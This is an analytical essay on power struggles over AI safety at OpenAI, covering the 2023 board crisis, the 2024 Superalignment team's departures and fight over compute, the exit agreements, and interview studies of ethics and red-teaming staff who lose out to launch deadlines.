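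That weekend the directors also considered merging with a competitor. By Sutskever's account, Toner told the board of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had made the first approach. Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and were excited about the idea, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the plan. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

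By now Murati was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages, which became evidence at the trial. At about 2.30 a.m. he asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and she answered that they were very bad. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". When he asked whether to send the board a letter from the employees, Murati thought it would make no difference, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

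On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI division. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also offered to hire every OpenAI employee. In the employees' letter, which Murati signed first, the signatories threatened to resign and join Altman and Brockman unless the board reinstated the two men.

Reports of the number of signatures vary, partly because people kept signing. Platformer reported that more than 95 per cent of employees had signed by mid-afternoon on Monday, and Field reported more than 750 signatures within days. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, gives more than 700 signatures from a staff of about 770. If the count passed 750, about 97 per cent of that staff had signed.

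Sutskever was one of them. He had spent most of the weekend off the internet and had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. In court he called switching sides a "Hail Mary" and said that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", the Observer reported. Early on Monday Murati had texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had signed.

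The two sides settled on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also came back, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

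### What the staff and Microsoft could withhold

OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make 750 other employees come to work. The company's value lay in its researchers' and engineers' knowledge and in the computers that Microsoft supplied. The directors controlled neither, which made them weak on Pfeffer and Salancik's account of power.

The letter might have worked on its own, but Microsoft's offer made it far more credible. Normally, each person who signs such a letter risks losing a salary and having to find a new job, and must trust that colleagues will leave too. Here everyone could move together, under the same two leaders, to a company that already ran OpenAI's computers. The INSEAD scholars remarked that highly paid experts "can play with power" when they have such an offer. In the bargaining model, Microsoft removed most of what the staff stood to lose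 from an open break, so almost all of the remaining loss would fall on the board.

Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That may well be true, but once every employee had heard of the plan, it worked as a job offer, whatever its purpose. Microsoft also had a say in the settlement. Nadella acknowledged discussing 14 possible directors with colleagues, who vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. He described Microsoft's input as suggestions, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

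The staff had money at stake too. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If OpenAI fell apart, they would have nothing to sell. People who admired Altman, people who wanted the money and people who feared chaos all signed the same letter, so it is hard to say how many signed because of the share sale.

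Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed the letter because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. The letter therefore shows that nearly everyone wanted the company to survive, but it is weaker evidence that they all trusted its chief executive.

The directors could have competed for that support by explaining themselves, but hardly tried. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour. Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as its main source, and she did not volunteer the information. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had mattered.

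Murati's own explanation is that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". These accounts are compatible, because a manager can want the board to know about the chief executive's faults without wanting it to dismiss him overnight. Murati had reportedly raised many of the same complaints with Altman directly a year earlier.

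### Was it safety against product?

Many people at the time understood the crisis as a fight between a cautious board and a chief executive in a hurry, and some evidence supports this. Sutskever helped lead the superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future models. Platformer mentioned reports that he was infuriated when OpenAI released custom chatbots earlier that month. These were a step towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* reported that the memos accused Altman of deceiving colleagues about safety protocols, according to the summary in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*.

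The best-documented example concerns the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that checked whether a model was safe enough to release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model, identified in the deposition as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, did not need to go through the board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she made sure the model went through the review anyway.

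If the lawyers had exempted the model, the launch would have gone ahead by default instead of waiting for approval. So this was a real dispute about a safeguard and who could waive it. But the evidence about what Altman did is thin. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, which contradicts the report that Murati sent it through one. Sutskever's memo had a section on the episode, but he relied entirely on Murati. By 2025 he realised that he had never known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

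The quarrel over Toner's paper is also hard to explain as a fight over safety between two settled camps. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. Sutskever, one of the company's leading safety researchers, had therefore sided with Altman against Toner only weeks before he voted with her against Altman.

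The directors described a different grievance. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and by then she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior managers. Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, wrote publicly that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

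The two executives who supplied the case against Altman were not acting for a safety team either. Murati ran research, product and safety together, and she called her criticisms "completely management related". Some of them could have come from a product manager. In notes from September 2022 she complained that priorities constantly changed, that leaders disagreed about the importance of the applied AI team, and that "doing what the users want" was not part of the company's culture. Sutskever also had a personal stake. Part of his memo accused Altman of telling him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

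The directors wanted a chief executive whose word they could rely on. Their announcement did not call for a pause in training, internal use or release. Some of them had a safety reason for wanting someone reliable. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher", and a board cannot delay a launch that it first hears about on Twitter. But safety and product staff both signed the letter. The dispute was between Altman's supporters, who included nearly everyone at the company, and a few people who had stopped trusting him.

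### Altman's answer, the WilmerHale review and the verdict

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court on 12 May 2026. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Taylor, still OpenAI's chair, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors.

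The strongest evidence for Altman's side on procedure comes from an investigation that OpenAI's new board commissioned. A special committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its broad discretion but hurriedly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

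The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. As 9to5Mac (2024) noted, it does not explain the loss of trust. However, Taylor said the review concluded that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). In response, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024).

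OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. But Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that her greatest concern about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had happened. The summary of the report is still fairly convincing about motive, because Altman's critics say much the same thing, but it doesn't establish whether he deceived the board.

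The trial made much more evidence public, all of it from people with interests at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. But Sutskever repeated his accusations against Altman even though he testified that he still held about $7 billion in OpenAI shares and so stood to lose a great deal by damaging the company. Murati also described Altman telling one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said the problems continued after his return. Two executives and two former directors described the same habit, so it probably existed in some form, although they had shared their impressions with one another and some of their stories rest on hearsay.

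Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission for profit, did not resolve who was right in the November 2023 dispute. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, PBS reported. Even a ruling on the merits would have been about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, and only indirectly about the dispute.

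### The four questions and the predictions

Only the four directors voted, and they left out the people whose cooperation they would need on the first morning. They had consulted Murati, but not closely enough. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, while the directors were counting on Murati to legitimize it.

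Some of the directors seemed willing to lose the company. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He could not accept that, since he felt he had put his life into OpenAI. Microsoft's offer made holding out pointless even for the other directors, because the researchers would have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could have stopped them.

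Once the board had acted, the default favoured the directors, because Altman was out unless they changed their minds. On Friday, failing to agree would have left OpenAI under a new chief executive, but by Monday, because of Microsoft and the letter, it would have left the company almost empty, with Altman leading most of its former staff elsewhere.

The board legally had the final say. Over the weekend, D'Angelo looked for an arrangement that the other directors would accept, but Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. By then, Altman, whom the board had dismissed, and Nadella, whose company was an investor without a board seat, were turning down terms on which the board might have settled.

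The case best supports the second of the five predictions, that threats to resign succeed when they are collective and costly to the company. The staff won within two days of writing the letter, and hardly anyone had to resign. The case also supports the fifth, that factions fight over information. Sutskever hid his memo from Altman, the directors complained mainly about what they had not been told, and Altman and Sutskever discussed removing a director who had criticised the company in public.

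The first prediction, that the default favours the side that holds it, fits this case less well, because the directors held the default and still lost. The bargaining model allows for this when a breakdown in talks would hurt one side far more than the other. A safeguard that makes launches wait for the safety team's consent could fail in the same way if staff threatened to leave over it.

The case does not directly test the third prediction, since nobody was bargaining over a pause, although the settlement was a partial compromise. Altman got his job back but spent almost four months without a board seat while lawyers examined his conduct. The case also does not test the fourth prediction, about visible incidents, because most employees and investors had seen no accident that would make them doubt Altman, and the board asked them to take its word. The directors themselves had earlier safety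 worries, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

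## The safety team departures at OpenAI, 2024

Ilya Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return in November 2023, though he didn't formally leave until May 2024. His absence hurt the Superalignment team, which he had led with the researcher Jan Leike. By the end of that month, Leike had also left and OpenAI had closed the team. The team had disagreed with the company mainly over its priorities, especially its use of computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised a share of that power to the team's field of research.

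### The promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* explained that the company's existing methods relied on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a vast scale.

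Almost all of the safety team's work runs on chips that research staff and the product team also want. In an experiment the team published in December 2023, for example, researchers trained a large model on the answers of a much weaker one, to mimic people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Chips are scarce and take months to arrive, so more money does not quickly solve a shortage. AI teams therefore fight over computing power as departments elsewhere fight over money, and a team's share is a fair measure of its standing.

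OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told its members what the figure meant. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

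The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the supply then doubled every year, the pledged 20 units would fall from 20 per cent of the supply in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024 and 2.5 per cent in 2026. The AI policy researcher Zack Stein-Perlman raised this problem in a May 2024 comment, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz included in *OpenAI: Exodus*, and wondered why people considered the commitment a big one. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of alignment, not to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute", so a manager could later count other groups' work towards the total.

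The pledge had no schedule and nobody to enforce one, so the Superalignment team still had to ask for chips like every other team. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its chips for the team, other teams would have had to bargain to use them.

### Requests for more chips

OpenAI's leaders reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter. Between reviews, a team could request extra computing power, known inside the company as "flex" compute. About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its budget never came near 20 per cent and that the leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals. Other executives, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Murati distrusted Altman and had supplied the board with much of its evidence against him, but she did not side with the safety team in the dispute over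 computing power.

These sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and their account favours the team. But Leike said publicly that the team had struggled for compute, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. There is therefore good evidence that the team received far less compute than it expected, though nobody has published the figures.

The sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, and sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough political capital to win the argument over chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts may be right. Sutskever's vote against Altman cannot explain earlier refusals to provide chips, but his absence would have made later refusals easier.

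### Leike's reasons and Altman's reply

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model. He praised the company's leaders, wrote that he was confident they would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", and mentioned a new project that meant a lot to him. Hetzner (2024) took this to suggest that he was not leaving over safety.

Leike at first posted only the words "I resigned". On Friday 17 May he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He wanted much more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society as well as alignment. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’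 over AI safety*). Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, described the team as an intended check on the researchers developing OpenAI's models, and took Leike to mean that it had too few resources and too little say. The team could advise on launches but could not block them, because they did not need its approval.

News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same day. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other teams.

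Altman first responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman then published a longer reply. They pointed to the safety work on GPT-4 and to the Preparedness Framework, the procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities that the company had adopted the year before. They promised rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", and wrote that it would be fine if safety work pushed back release dates. They did not mention the 20 per cent or the refused requests. Mowshowitz thought the reply contained nothing new. This is nearly right, but outsiders could hold the company to the remark about release dates.

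### The exit agreements

Most of the safety researchers who left before Leike had said little about why. On 17 May the news site Vox reported a possible reason. OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. According to Vox's Kelsey Piper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, those who refused could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

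The company got people to agree in two steps, according to Mowshowitz. New employees signed a contract that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or their units, OpenAI's version of shares, would fall to zero. A general release normally means giving up the right to sue. Employees discovered only on leaving that OpenAI's release also banned criticism for life. Those who signed were still at risk, because they could sell their units only at events the company ran, and it could shut them out.

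*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* dates the practice to at least 2019. It came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the governance team, refused to sign when he quit in April 2024 and gave Piper the details. He was prepared to lose equity that made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth. In the bargaining model, such a contract weakens the safety faction as a confidentiality agreement does and also puts each member's savings at risk.

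Altman wrote on 18 May that he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, and Altman had signed some of the documents, according to Gizmodo. A signature makes his explanation less convincing, though it does not prove that he read them closely. In some cases OpenAI had given departing staff only a week to decide.

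Altman and two other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its exit papers and released most former employees from it, except those it had also promised not to criticize, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

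Employees won a change to the exit terms in less than a week, while the Superalignment team had asked for chips for months and got little. Publicity helped, and so did the number of people who would benefit. Anyone with shares had a reason to want the clause removed, whatever they thought about AI safety, and removing it didn't require taking chips from any team.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account while governments did not oversee them effectively. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking, and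 that whistleblower laws offered little help because they mainly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. It would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
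3. It would let staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last principle was the most contentious, because a company cannot easily accept employees deciding when its procedures have failed. The signatories partly addressed this objection by agreeing that employees should try an anonymous internal route first, once a good one existed.

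The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. None of the thirteen threatened any action if the companies refused. By contrast, about 1,337 AI employees, by Clark's count, supported the 2026 statement on pacing AI development, which the companies endorsed.

### Who left later, and what they said

Kokotajlo estimated in an interview with Goldman (2024), published in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of some 30 employees who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI by August 2024. He did not think those who left had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. This was one former employee's estimate, and it covered only AGI safety. In May, Goldman (2024) had noted in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that many dozens of people at OpenAI still worked on AI safety more broadly.

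Not all the departures were protests. Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left in the six months to May 2024, but OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Saunders declined to give a reason when he resigned that February. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment, and said that a lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Murati and McGrew, who had helped refuse the Superalignment team's requests, both left in September without citing safety.

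Daniel Kokotajlo said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left in May 2024 and warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, although he also wanted more freedom to publish.

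The company reorganised its safety staff again in 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, early in the year it broke up the seven-person team it had created in September 2024 to promote its founding mission, and moved the members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that month. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July too, making her vice-president of research and safety, and disputes between safety and research staff now go to her first. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that the company had placed safety staff under a research leader.

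David Robinson resigned in the autumn, around the time OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers. The Chinese technology publication 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that finding and fixing problems after release "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI responded that it keeps improving its safeguards.

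Some online critics replied that people who resign for reasons of conscience should first disclose how much they earned from their shares. The request is reasonable, but wealth mostly affects when people can afford to speak. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he had helped write the rules that Altman and Brockman once cited in the company's defence, and had concluded that rules were not enough.

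### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He had seen Nigeria's railways remain poor despite competition from lorries, although economists tended to assume that exit would force an organisation to improve. The customers who cared most about service, and would have complained most effectively, switched to lorries. The railway could operate without their fares because the state covered its losses.

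The people at OpenAI who were most worried about the company's direction had the strongest reason to leave, and investors and customers kept paying after they left. Each departure removed someone who could have argued at the next launch meeting, checked a test or backed a colleague's objection. It also shifted majority opinion inside the company. Kokotajlo warned that those who remained were at risk of groupthink, because employees judge what is reasonable partly by what most of their colleagues believe.

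A researcher who gives up a good job to make a complaint is easier to believe than one who complains but stays. The law and policy site Lawfare observed that people might once have dismissed the board's fight with Altman as ordinary corporate politics, but the resignations of 2024 made that harder. However, as long as exit agreements banned criticism, outsiders could not tell whether an employee who left with a friendly farewell was content or wanted to keep their shares.

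The departures also strengthened OpenAI's rivals. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue the same kind of research, and Sutskever founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. Losing them hurt OpenAI's safety faction, but it may not have hurt safety across the industry if the researchers could do more useful work elsewhere.

Hirschman also noticed that exit works differently when the harm is public. A passenger who gives up on a bad railway escapes it, but a safety researcher who leaves an AI company would still have to live with any disaster it caused. He thought people in this position have a reason to stay longer than they otherwise would, and to keep fighting the organisation after they leave. Kokotajlo stayed longer than he later wished he had, and in August 2024, after leaving, he and Saunders wrote to a California senator to criticise OpenAI's opposition to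 SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models.

### Why the resignations moved OpenAI less than the 2023 letter

Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them might leave, but that leverage ends once they have left. The staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023 still had their jobs, and the board could keep them by meeting one clear demand. Leike explained his reasons only after resigning, when giving his team the chips it wanted would no longer have kept him.

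A second reason is that a lone resignation is a weak threat in the bargaining model. Suppose that 14 safety researchers want a launch delayed, and that in a break they would lose the equivalent of two weeks of pause. If one of them threatens to leave, the company might stand to lose the equivalent of only half a week. Under a launch default the formula gives (0.5 − 2)/2, which is negative, so there is no pause. The same is true for each researcher who threatens alone. If all 14 threatened to leave together, nobody could cover for them. If the company then stood to lose the equivalent of ten weeks, the pause would be (10 − 2)/2, or four weeks.

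Even acting together, the safety researchers could not have matched the 2023 letter, which nearly the whole company signed with jobs waiting at Microsoft. Nobody made such an offer to a team of 25, and ChatGPT would have kept working without them. Goldman reported that OpenAI had also hired hundreds of people since ChatGPT's launch, often with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing. A safety petition would have had to persuade employees who had joined for other reasons.

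### Was the research less useful, or better done elsewhere?

OpenAI's leaders may have refused the team chips because they thought that studying how to control a hypothetical superintelligence would achieve less than testing the models they were about to release, rather than because the team was weak. Altman and Brockman's reply, which emphasized testing and "empirical understanding", gives this explanation some support. Many respected researchers would have agreed with that priority, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun, who considered the fear of AGI overblown. If so, the refusals were ordinary management, closer to Allison's Model I than to factional politics. The source's claim that the shortage began before the board crisis also supports this reading, because a shortage that old could not have been revenge on Sutskever.

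Some of the work continued elsewhere. Kokotajlo, who had no wish to defend OpenAI, told Goldman that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. OpenAI had always expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that it was keeping its pledge of computing power in another form. The pledge could also be read as not requiring most of that computing power until the fourth year.

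But the leaders left a public promise in place while refusing requests for much smaller amounts. If they had simply lost faith in the programme, they could have said so and revised the pledge. The team's modest output is weak evidence against its ideas, because one of Kahn's sources said a lack of chips had held back the more ambitious ones. Research on AGI safety had also produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models, so the leaders had commercial reasons to value it.

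The list made by Leike, the head of alignment, is the strongest evidence that the dispute was about more than one research programme. He thought OpenAI was also neglecting security, monitoring and preparedness, which matter for the next few models and are the kind of practical work that Altman and Brockman said they preferred. A low opinion of superintelligence research may well explain part of the team's small budget, but it cannot explain his complaint about this practical work.

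## Launch deadlines against safety tests

Most disputes between safety teams and product teams end without a resignation or a board vote. The safety team asks for another week of tests or a change to a feature, the product team has a launch date to meet, and they settle it in a meeting or a chat thread. These disputes rarely become public, but researchers have interviewed technology workers about them in at least four studies. Two OpenAI launches, in May 2024 and April 2025, show in more detail how they unfold at a company that trains leading models.

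### Four interview studies

Technology companies hired people to work on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" before ChatGPT appeared. They check, for example, whether a model works equally well for different groups of people or spreads false information. They do the work of a safety team, but mostly deal with more ordinary harms than the Superalignment team did.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. They included engineers, product managers, lawyers and policy staff, and 11 of them did this work voluntarily on top of another job. The main finding was that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, chiefly from the press and regulators. Some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation,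 found out about a problem.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. It concludes that product teams hold the power, since product managers control the time and money a fix would need, and that launches take priority.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. They were engineers, product managers, researchers and others who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, and they could usually measure a problem but often could not make a product team fix it. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company is willing to launch.

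The most recent study concerns red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. Their main finding was that organisations tended to treat red teaming as a last check before release, and resisted results that would force expensive changes.

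### Late consultation and dependence on product managers

In Ren and colleagues' study, 11 interviewees described red teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. Serious problems are harder to fix that late. Replacing a bad dataset at the planning stage may take a few meetings, but replacing it after training means training the model again. Such rework increases what the product team loses by pausing, so in the bargaining model the team will accept only a shorter pause.

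One contractor in the study tested weather-prediction software and found a way to switch off the sensors that supplied its data. Managers were pleased with the tests at first because they thought the fake disaster warnings might help with social media promotion. When they understood that the fault was in the basic design, they were furious and ordered the testers to stop. Another interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

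Ethics staff also ask for less when they are consulted late. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams nearly always thought about these issues at the very end, so the interviewee now focused on fixes that were still possible and spent less time recommending new data. Another said that some teams kept their release dates secret. An outsider reading the final requests would underestimate the disagreement, because the staff had already dropped those they expected to lose.

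Product managers are rarely hostile. A former ethics worker at a large company told Ali and colleagues that nobody opposed the ethics staff's suggestions, but teams would say, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." The ethics staff also needed product managers' help to get access to the model, learn how it worked and pay for any new data. At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, the product team did not give testers access to the version that customers would use, so the testers had to write their own programs to collect its answers.

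Product teams could launch without the AI ethics teams' help. In Hickson and colleagues' theory of power inside organisations, a unit is weak when work goes on without it. The ethics teams were easy to overlook. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

A formal review does not necessarily change a launch deadline. At one company with written AI ethics guidelines and established release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a high-priority project was told that the product would ship in three months and "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The review gave the scientist a formal role in the decision process, but the launch was still the default.

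### Who has to prove what

Whoever wants to depart from the default usually has to prove their case. Suppose everyone at a company agrees, after some tests, that a model has a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault. The company launches if the safety team must show that a fault is more likely than not, but waits if the product team must show that the chance is below 10 per cent, even though the evidence and everyone's opinion of it are the same.

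In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, ethics staff usually bore this burden, and the standard could be very high. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving harmful material alone would lose the company more money than slowing its spread. The intern never saw evidence that concrete while working there, so the company kept favouring engagement.

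Product teams can make their case using the measures managers already use. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees contrasted a warning about possible harm with a promise to add 20 per cent to the company's main target by the end of the quarter.

Measuring a problem does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Some ethics teams persuaded their companies to include a fairness measure in the system that engineers use for A/B tests, which compare how groups of users respond to different versions of a product. One interviewee said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Engineers who received fairness tools sometimes asked what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85, and often nobody could tell them. Without an agreed pass mark, a safety team that reports a low score cannot say that the model has failed.

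### The personal cost of objecting

Product managers get credit for meeting deadlines, while people who delay a launch may damage their careers. A former ethics worker at a large company told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Another, who had started a company's AI ethics work, left because they might discover a serious fault near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Ali and colleagues found that the strain was often worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who felt a stronger duty to speak up and had more to fear from doing so.

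The volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study had a related problem. Their managers assessed them on their official jobs, so they struggled to get credit for finding faults in a model, and some risked their chances of promotion. In the bargaining model, all these problems raise *a*, the safety faction's loss from an open break. They also affect people one at a time, whereas a delayed launch is a loss that the whole product team will complain about together.

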